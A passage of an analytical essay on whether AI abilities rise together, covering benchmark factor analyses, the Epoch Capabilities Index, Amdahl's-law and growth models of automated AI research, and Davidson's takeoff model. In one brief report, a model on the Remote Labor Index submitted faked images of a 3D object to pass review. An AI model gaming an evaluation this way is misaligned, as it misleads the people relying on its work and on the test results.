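| Hanson: understanding does not follow a ranking | weakened | unaffected | unaffected |
| Kelly: animals and machines fit no single order | defeated | defeated for general intelligence | unaffected for narrower abilities |
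| Chilson and Schwitzgebel: every choice of weights is arbitrary | defeated | defeated for general intelligence | unaffected for narrower abilities |
| Fodor: "intelligence" changes its meaning | defeated if it means many abilities | unaffected if it means one quantity | defeated if it means one quantity like IQ |
| Szabo: particular operations grow separately | weakened | unaffected | weakened |
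| Vinding: progress depends on tools and institutions | unaffected | unaffected | defeated unless the tools keep pace |

The early Stanford entry raised the same doubt about ranking as Kelly did, but did not develop it.

Without a ranking of all minds, general intelligence has no units and cannot determine the rate of anything, so the one-dimensional model cannot be defended as a description of all minds. But someone can give up general intelligence, as Chalmers did, and make the same assumptions about skill at building AI. The objections to ranking do not apply to this version. Neither do Atkins's and Fodor's doubts about whether intelligence brings skill at building AI, because this version starts from that skill. Szabo's and Vinding's objections still apply, since the skill may consist of parts that grow separately and may depend on things outside the AI.

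### The abilities that AI research uses

Four of the eight premises in the argument from the mailing lists relied on a single scale of intelligence. Each of those four has a version that refers only to AI research.

If "intelligence" means skill at AI research, the premise that a more intelligent AI is better at improving AI becomes the claim that an AI better at AI research makes faster progress in it. This is nearly true by definition, although the AI would have to direct its research at building AIs that are better at AI research rather than, for example, cheaper chatbots.

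The premise that each gain leads to another at least as large needs a unit for measuring gains, and time can provide one. If an AI takes a month to do research that used to take it a year, it has become twelve times faster at that work, however anyone judges its intelligence. People can still disagree about diminishing returns, but they would be disagreeing about research speed.

The premise that nothing stops the process now requires only that the abilities used in AI research rise together. These include writing and correcting code, thinking of ideas, deciding which to test, interpreting the results and keeping a long project on course. An AI that wrote code a thousand times faster than people but was no better at choosing experiments might improve only slowly, as Szabo would expect.

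A hard takeoff in AI research does not require that skill at AI design bring skill at everything else. That assumption matters for what happens after the takeoff. If the AI can train other systems to do biology or engineering, those abilities can come later and need not improve at the same pace as its skill at AI design.

Ranking systems on five research abilities requires much less than ranking all minds on a single scale. If the five abilities are independent, the chance that one of two random systems is better than the other at all of them is 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 512 for ten abilities. The five research abilities are probably also more closely related than a random selection of mental skills, since developers can train for all of them with the same kinds of project.

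This is still a lot to require, because judging which idea deserves a month of computing time may have little in common with writing code well. But the list does not include everyday vision, manual skill, humour or tact. Throughout a hard takeoff, an AI could therefore keep making mistakes that no child would make, and people who relied on those mistakes as a sign that it was still below the human level would get no warning.

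## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

A takeoff in AI research requires several research skills to improve at about the same time. Test results give some evidence about whether they will. Developers and outside testers test each new AI model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and have results for hundreds of models. If the models that are best at one kind of task are usually best at the others too, a single number may describe the abilities of AI systems fairly well, even though no single number can rank all possible minds.

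### How factor analysis works

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He suggested that one underlying ability, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. Psychologists have since studied such patterns with factor analysis, a family of methods for finding how few numbers can summarise many test scores.

To apply the method to AI, a researcher makes a table with one row for each model and one column for each test, and rescales the columns so that every test has the same average and spread. The researcher then calculates the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is called the first principal component, and is roughly the general factor. If it accounts for 90% of the variation, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table.

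The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. If every pair among k tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)·r) / k

of the variation. With five tests and r = 0.7, this is 76%. With five unrelated tests it is still 20%, because any one test supplies a fifth of the total. A large share is therefore less impressive when the tests are few. For people, the usual share is 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

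### Studies of language models

The first studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is skill at predicting text. They warned that a change to a model might improve one ability and impair another. But the three factors were related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning, 0.43 with language modelling and 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's size.

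In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed far more models and found a general factor that affected every test, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. As Krakauer explains, they preferred to call the result general achievement because the tests seemed to measure what the models had learned and gave little evidence of skill at unfamiliar problems. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar general factor in tests of Danish.

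A third study from that year, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), covered 77 models that had completed only the first stage of training. The first component of their scores was close to an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third emphasised mainly programming. According to the paper, such results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers choose.

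The best-known analysis is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025. Its first component gave positive and fairly even weights to tests of science, mathematics, programming and common sense. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Epoch filled gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they were.

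Two studies from 2026 also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the largest recent sample. Krakauer used a small sample but tracked the factor over time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | three related factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | general factor, 66% of variation |
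| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, 2024 | not given here | 8 | general factor, 75% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from 39 | general factor, about 50%, and a doubtful second one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | general factor, 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | general factor, 90% |

The shares are not directly comparable because each study used different tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between findings of one factor and findings of three partly to test batteries that leave out important abilities. Still, every study in the table since 2023 has found that a model's results on some tests predict its results on others well.

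### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because old models get almost nothing right on the newest tests and new models get almost everything right on the oldest. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

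The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope s for each benchmark. In its standard form, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty scores 88%, and one 20 points below scores 12%.

For example, suppose one model scores 88% on an old test and 50% on a harder one, and a later model scores 88% on the harder test and 50% on a new one. If all three tests have a slope of 0.1, the later model is 20 points more capable. The formula also predicts that the earlier model would score 12% on the new test, which it has never taken. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using such a scale to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, including one that automated AI research might cause.

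Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no upper limit. Lewis compares these points to IQ points, whose size also depends on a statistical model's assumptions. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another.

Different benchmarks rank AI models in only roughly the same order. Epoch compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. Benchmarks in different categories agreed almost as well (median 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (median 0.79). If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time.

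If ten abilities all correlate as strongly as the median pair of benchmarks, one model beats the other on all ten in about 40% of random pairs, compared with 1 in 512 if the abilities are unrelated. AI models are therefore much easier to rank than minds with unrelated abilities would be, but in most pairs each model still beats the other on at least one ability.

### What a common factor cannot show

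Two unrelated abilities can rise together over the years. In an invented example, two companies each release one model a year. One always concentrates on coding and the other on biology.

| Year | Coding company's model | Biology company's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | coding 20, biology 10 | coding 10, biology 20 |
| 2 | coding 60, biology 50 | coding 50, biology 60 |
| 3 | coding 100, biology 90 | coding 90, biology 100 |

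Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at biology. Yet across all six models the two abilities have a correlation of 0.95, and the general factor accounts for 98% of the variation. This factor mostly reflects that later models are better at everything, perhaps because both companies used more computing power each year.

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own correlations. Krakauer tried to correct for it by subtracting the improvement expected from each model's release date. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the pattern but not most of it. His correction does not remove the effect of model size, though. Models released at the same time can differ greatly in size, and larger ones tend to be better at many things.

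He also found signs that the factor was weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released later. The last group was released after developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts. But that group contained only four models, and a single factor would account for roughly 60% of the variation even if their scores on the four tests were random. The earlier fall also rests on few models, eight in one period and seven in the other.

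Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between abilities is weaker than it looks, because his method itself produces negative correlations. After he removed the general factor from five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing a factor that weights all the tests about equally leaves differences that add up to nearly zero for each model, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs of tests that still correlated positively are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

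A general factor can also have more than one cause. Epoch distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one ability controls performance on all kinds of task, from a "contingent" one, in which each ability takes separate work and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch took the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence, though Epoch notes that such training might also improve other skills.

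The difference matters for a hard takeoff because in the deep world, an AI that improved the underlying ability would become better at everything at once. In the contingent world, it would have to improve coding, experimental judgement and the other research skills separately, much as people do now.

Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so the test has no effect on the general factor. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a takeoff might stall on such an ability.

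### When different weights reverse a ranking

A strong general factor leaves plenty of room for disagreement about which of two similar models is better. Suppose two models take a test of coding and a test of research planning, with these results:

| | Coding | Planning | Equal weights | 30% coding, 70% planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63.5 |

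System A leads if the tests count equally, but system B leads if coding's weight falls below about 45%, as it does when planning counts for 70%. The right weights depend on the work someone wants done.

Similar reversals happen among the leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but lost 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering. These differences are small, and METR (2026) warns that its own measurements are too imprecise to show whether one model is 10% or 20% better than the last. When two models are this close, the choice of tests and weights can easily decide which ranks first.

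### Different time horizons for different work

METR's trend in time horizons comes mainly from software tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. The horizons differed enormously in length across domains, but most grew at broadly similar rates.

On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate websites and ordinary computer programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling these skills were about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks were part of the problem. In one of the benchmarks, they caused 75% of the failures that its developers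 examined.

Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the ratio between the two grows 16-fold.

A constant delay is compatible with a strong general factor, because abilities can rise together from very different levels. A widening gap is harder to reconcile with the one-dimensional model, since one number cannot represent two abilities that grow at different rates. METR found no kind of work on which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it cautioned that most of its evidence came from benchmarks, which are cheap to run and mark and therefore easy to train for. It had hardly any data on work where AI was very weak, and it added that the speed of automation would probably depend on the last skills to be automated.

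A time horizon makes little sense for some tasks. A video's length has little effect on whether an AI can answer questions about it, probably because an hour-long video does not require many more reasoning steps than a short one. For such tasks, METR recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers instead.

### GPT-5's full marks and its zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system that matched such an adult in all of them would score 100.

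| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at seven abilities and no worse at the other three, so it ranks higher however anyone weights them. But its profile is unlike that of any educated adult. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, an ability that includes remembering a person's corrections between conversations.

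In the total, a strength can offset a weakness, since six extra points in mathematics raise it as much as six in memory. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is zero for both models because each has a score of zero. The ordinary average is more suitable for a job that can be arranged around a weakness, for example by keeping notes for an AI that forgets, and the geometric mean for a job that requires all ten abilities.

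The ten-point limit also hides unevenness among the abilities that reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measured skills that educated people commonly have, so an AI far better at mathematics than any mathematician would get the same ten points as GPT-5.

### The Riemann hypothesis and freelance work

AI has since gone far beyond that limit in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

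People needed longer to understand the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he successfully checked all 175,187 files and was writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a much more modest result on everyday work, a 41.3% success rate for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced this index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It contains 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed for pay, typically in 11.5 hours each, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Human reviewers compare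 the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it.

An AI company can therefore have one system that helps solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics and another that fails on most freelance projects. But these results measure different things, since the proof is a single outstanding success with a mathematician involved, while 41.3% is an average over many projects that the AI did alone. Mathematical work in Lean also has the advantage that a computer can check every attempt, which isn't possible for an animation or a floor plan.

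A Chinese report on the index, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes how hard it is to mark such work. AI markers overestimated the success rate of one recent model almost threefold. In one project, a model submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional object, and a marker could tell only by opening the file and examining the object. The report also finds that, unlike in programming, projects that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI.

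The low success rate is better evidence of a gap than of a lasting obstacle, because it has risen so fast. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and the top rate was 41.3% four months later. Some of this rise came from changes in how the models were run. In July, a second AI checked the work and sent it back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for its rivals. Even so, AI systems improved at both freelance work and mathematics during the same year, as one would expect if there were a general factor.

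### How far one number predicts performance

A capability index is most useful for comparing models released years apart on tests similar to those it already includes. It would have correctly predicted that GPT-5 would beat GPT-4 at mathematics, programming and science. It is much less useful for choosing between two leading models released around the same time, where a specialised score or testing them on the actual work is a better guide. Epoch says that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite excelling in their field.

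The index also does not show whether a model is good enough for a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models some of the regular tasks of Epoch's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the two leading models met an average of 65% of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November and reported that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Benchmarks usually compare models with earlier ones on tasks that are easy to mark, so a model can get a record score and still fall well short of what an employer needs.

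For the takeoff argument, the evidence supports a limited version of the claim that abilities rise together. The skills that benchmarks measure have improved together while people were working hard to improve all of them. The tests thoroughly cover coding, which AI research needs, but none of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's general factor directly measures whether a model can choose an experiment worth a month of computing time. A model could therefore rise quickly on the index while its judgement about research improved slowly.

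## How self-improvement works when abilities are uneven

An AI that writes excellent code but chooses experiments badly can still speed up AI research. We can't use the growth equation from earlier to calculate by how much, because it contains only one ability. Two small models with more parts show how uneven abilities change the result. They use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and neither is a forecast.

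### One step that stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI then makes 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster, and the other 10 days' worth stays as it was. The fast part now takes 0.9 days, so the whole project takes 10.9 days and research is about 9 times faster. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program. If a share s of the work becomes m times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

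1 / (1 − s + s/m)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

Unevenness therefore delays a takeoff. An AI could keep improving for years at 90% of research, and set records on every test of those skills, without ever making research as a whole more than 10 times as fast as before.

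The table also gives a reason to worry about a sudden jump in research speed. When AI masters the last slow step, research goes from 9 times its original speed to 100 times. If the other skills have become 10,000 times faster by then, it goes from 10 times to 10,000 times. The longer the slow step lasts while everything else improves, the larger the jump when AI masters it. This is an overhang, with ability as the unused resource. Someone measuring only the overall speed of research would see it level off just before the jump.

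How suddenly research speeds up depends on how AI gains the last ability it needs. If AI first makes the slow tenth of the work twice as fast, research reaches 17 times its original speed, and if it makes that tenth ten times as fast, research reaches 53 times. If those improvements take years, the rise will too. But if a single new model can do the slow step as well as all the others, the rise could take only as long as deploying the model.

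OpenAI wrote in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In the example above, the slow step grows from 10% to 92% of the project's time. To improve a model, the company wrote, researchers must think of a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the successful ideas into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Some slow steps have already become easier, though. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

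Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same kinds of work in the same proportions. Real researchers can change the proportions, for example by running fewer slow experiments and preparing each one better. How far they can do this depends on how well labour and computing power can substitute for each other, and estimates of that vary widely. OpenAI had to rearrange its own work in August, when new security rules restricted where its researchers could run the Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the amount freed. It is hard to know whether the replacement experiments were as useful.

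### Two abilities that improve each other

In the first model, nothing the AI does makes the slow step faster. In practice its strengths might help it overcome its weaknesses. Let x be an AI's skill at writing research code and y its skill at judging which experiments are worth running. Suppose that better judgement greatly speeds up progress in coding, and that better code speeds up progress in judgement only a little:

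x′ = 4y and y′ = 0.25x

Here x′ and y′ are the yearly rates at which the two skills rise. An AI that starts with both skills at 1 develops like this:

| Years | x (coding) | y (judgement) | x divided by y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 18 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 50 | 12.6 | 4.0 |

The ratio of x to y settles at 4. An AI that began with x at 10 and y at 0.5 would approach the same ratio from above. Once x is four times y, the first equation gives x′ = x and the second gives y′ = y, so both skills grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per year and double about every eight months.

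From then on, one number describes the growth of the whole system, even though its abilities stay as uneven as ever. Critics of the single scale are right that such an AI has no one level of ability in any deep sense, but it can still have a single growth curve.

The growth rate is the square root of the product of the two links, √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Halving the weak link lowers the rate to 0.71 for both skills. If coding no longer helps judgement, judgement stays at 1 and coding rises in a straight line by 4 points a year. Coding then reaches 41 after ten years, compared with about 55,000 with the weak link at 0.25.

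At the start, coding grows at a rate of 4 per year and judgement at 0.25. A forecaster who tested only coding and assumed its growth rate would last would predict a level of 55 after one year, when the true figure is about 6. This mistake is easy to make with real AI systems, because benchmarks test coding much more thoroughly than research judgement.

The same reasoning works for more than two abilities. In a model of this kind, if each ability helps all the others, directly or through a chain, the abilities settle into fixed proportions and all grow at the same rate. Whether this produces a hard takeoff depends on how strong the links are and whether they change. At a rate of 1 per year, a thousandfold rise takes about seven years. If both links were twenty times as strong, it would take about four months. If the links also strengthened as the abilities grew, as they did in the example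 that answered Fodor's dilemma, the growth rate itself would rise.

Much therefore depends on whether the weak link exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI can improve at general tasks without improving at the research activities that hold development back, and that more research does not always produce a better system. It concludes that the existence of feedback "supplies no growth law by itself".

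### Davidson's model of 2023

The most influential attempt to quantify a takeoff with uneven abilities is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. There also had to be enough computing power to run a copy of the AI in place of each person doing the work.

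AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson admitted that 20% was fairly arbitrary. He thought that 5% might mean little more than self-driving cars, and that at 50% AI might already have transformed the world. Bostrom measures takeoff from the human level. Davidson started earlier because he thought the larger disagreement was about the period before that, when AI is weaker than people overall but already has enormous effects.

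Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the training software. His best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

He then estimated how fast developers would cross this gap, adding one consideration at a time:

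| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate with human investment only | 8 |
| More careful treatment of human investment and its limits | 12 |
| AI speeds up research and the economy as it automates more tasks | 5 |
| Many simulations, in which the gap is typically smaller | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

In the rough estimate, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to close. The third row adds the feedback loop, which removes seven of the twelve years. The model includes bottlenecks at that stage, because the tasks AI can't yet do limit the benefit from the tasks it can do.

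The median simulation took 2.9 years. One in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5. Most of the simulations shorter than a year began with a small gap and a training run that used a small share of the world's chips, so developers could cross much of the gap by spending more. Davidson also calculated how long AI took to go from doing 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to doing all of them. The median was longer, 4.3 years, because AI might be well into automating research before it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

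After the 100% mark, Davidson expected AI to far surpass human ability in less than a year. Software was already doubling in quality about once a year, and he thought full automation would increase research effort more than tenfold. A tenfold increase would at first shorten the doubling time to about five weeks. His best guess was therefore a hard takeoff when measured from the human level, but it would follow about three years in which AI visibly took over the economy's mental work.

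In his model, which tasks an AI can do depends only on its effective compute. Tasks differ in difficulty, so AI can do some long before others, but an AI with more effective compute can do everything that one with less can. The model is therefore one-dimensional, although it produces an uneven profile of abilities.

Davidson listed several weaknesses in his model. It assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, which excludes the possibility that a new idea was essential. It also leaves out training data, assumes that software improves smoothly with effort, and ignores delays in developing and deploying AI. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for some of these weaknesses. His median stayed at three years, but his range widened, with a one in ten chance of less than four months and a one in ten chance of more than twenty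 years.

Other objections were about the model's inputs. It has sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, and nobody had good measurements of several of the most important. At roughly a tenfold rise every two years, the model's plausible range for the gap alone gives anything from two to sixteen years. Sceptics also asked why automated workers should concentrate on AI research when drug design or stock trading might pay better. This seems less of a problem now that a few companies own both the models and the chips and have said they want to automate their own research.

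The comparison between rows of the table is probably the model's most durable result. With the same gap and investment, partial automation cut the time by more than half, well before AI could do everything.

### What the later models changed

Forethought's 2025 analysis, the source of the earlier estimates of the returns exponent r, leaves out growth in hardware and spending and considers only software progress on a fixed stock of chips. It found that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might create dramatically better ones within months. This is much faster than Davidson's three years, mainly because the analysis measures from a later starting point. Once AI can do every research task, the tasks that only people could do are no longer a bottleneck, but they may already have delayed that point by years.

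In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats the result of such an efficiency explosion as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on raising its intelligence and would presumably choose the better mix of the two. That is reasonable once AI can do all the research, but it doesn't help predict when AI will acquire the last research skill.

Ord also sets out the equation from growth economics that many of these models start from:

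A′ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises in proportion to A, so A′ is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The growth rate of A then rises only if λ is larger than β. If β is 0.5, for example, the growth rate rises when λ is 0.6 and gradually falls when λ is 0.4.

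If progress grows as the number of researchers raised to the power λ, a thousand times as many researchers produce only about 32 times as much progress when λ is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about limits of this kind. Some ideas can't be tested until others have worked, however many copies of the AI are running, so these limits act like the serial part of a task in Amdahl's law.

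Other models include what Forethought left out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes several research sectors that improve one another, much as x and y do above. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help people who write software. A second loop runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

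In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough, but most of the disagreement is about whether it will. Ord's theorem is a reason not to take the singularity literally, since new chips and factories can't arrive at ever shorter intervals. Six years would also count as a soft takeoff, although the last part could be very fast.

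*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, describes growth as explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Today, diminishing returns to capital prevent this, because machines still need people to work with them. Once AI can replace some of those people, spending on computers can raise output, and the extra output can pay for more computers.

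The models of autumn 2026 cover in more detail how the loop might break. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers cases in which research still needs people, computing power or data, and others in which a richer economy buys enough chips and data to loosen the limit. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. It also defines a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. An AI that is permanently slow at one step of research could make research nine times faster and still not meet the weaker condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise names computing power for experiments and data for training as the inputs that might slow the loop. Davidson's 2023 model included only computing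 power for experiments.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates efficiency from capability, in effect splitting Davidson's effective compute in two. But it still measures capability as the share of research tasks AI can do, and that single number doesn't show which tasks are missing. Suppose one AI can do everything except fix broken chips in a data centre, and another can do everything except decide what to study. Both might score 95%, but a company could easily hire technicians to help the first, while the second would depend on a few experienced researchers for every important decision.

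### OpenAI's success rates in November 2026

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI measured this kind of unevenness inside its own research organisation by estimating how often its coding agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

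Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

How much an agent speeds up a researcher depends on the time spent handing over and checking work, as well as on the agent's success rate. If a task takes a researcher three hours, handing it to an agent and checking the result takes twenty minutes, and the researcher does the whole task when the agent fails, then the researcher is on average 1.1 times as fast at a success rate of 23%, 1.2 times at 25%, 1.5 times at 46% and 3.1 times at 79%.

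If a researcher split their time equally between the last two kinds of work, the overall speed-up would be 1.7. Making the agents perfect at monitoring would raise that to 2.1, and bringing their serving code up to 79% would raise it to 3.1 instead. As agents improve, a growing share of the remaining gain comes from the work they do worst.

A success rate on serving code doesn't show that serving code is the bottleneck in OpenAI's research. A task holds up the whole process only if it takes a lot of time and the process can't continue without it, and a success rate measures neither. People can write the serving code while other work continues. An agent that fails at a task on its own may also do most of it with some guidance. OpenAI reported in September that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

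The rise since March is similarly ambiguous. The agents improved, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. If researchers stopped delegating hopeless tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same, as OpenAI itself warned. More importantly, the rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Deciding which line of research to follow may be the hardest part of the work to automate, and if researchers never delegate that decision, the rates don't measure how well agents make it.

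The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews and a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. Researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce important insights for the early training of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the two-ability model, these accounts are a small piece of evidence that the weak link exists. One researcher, however, had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

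The survey also asked what researchers would give up to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If the agents are worth the same in both answers, researchers value 30% of their computing power as much as 40% of their staff, which would fit with computing power becoming the tighter limit. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may not match what researchers would actually do.

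Anthropic's measure is closer to the share of work in Amdahl's law. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by the time people would need, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude provided some of the ratings. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR's staff attributed a larger speed-up to AI, 1.7 or 1.8 times. The two figures measure different things, but they are consistent if Claude also helps with much of the work that people still lead.

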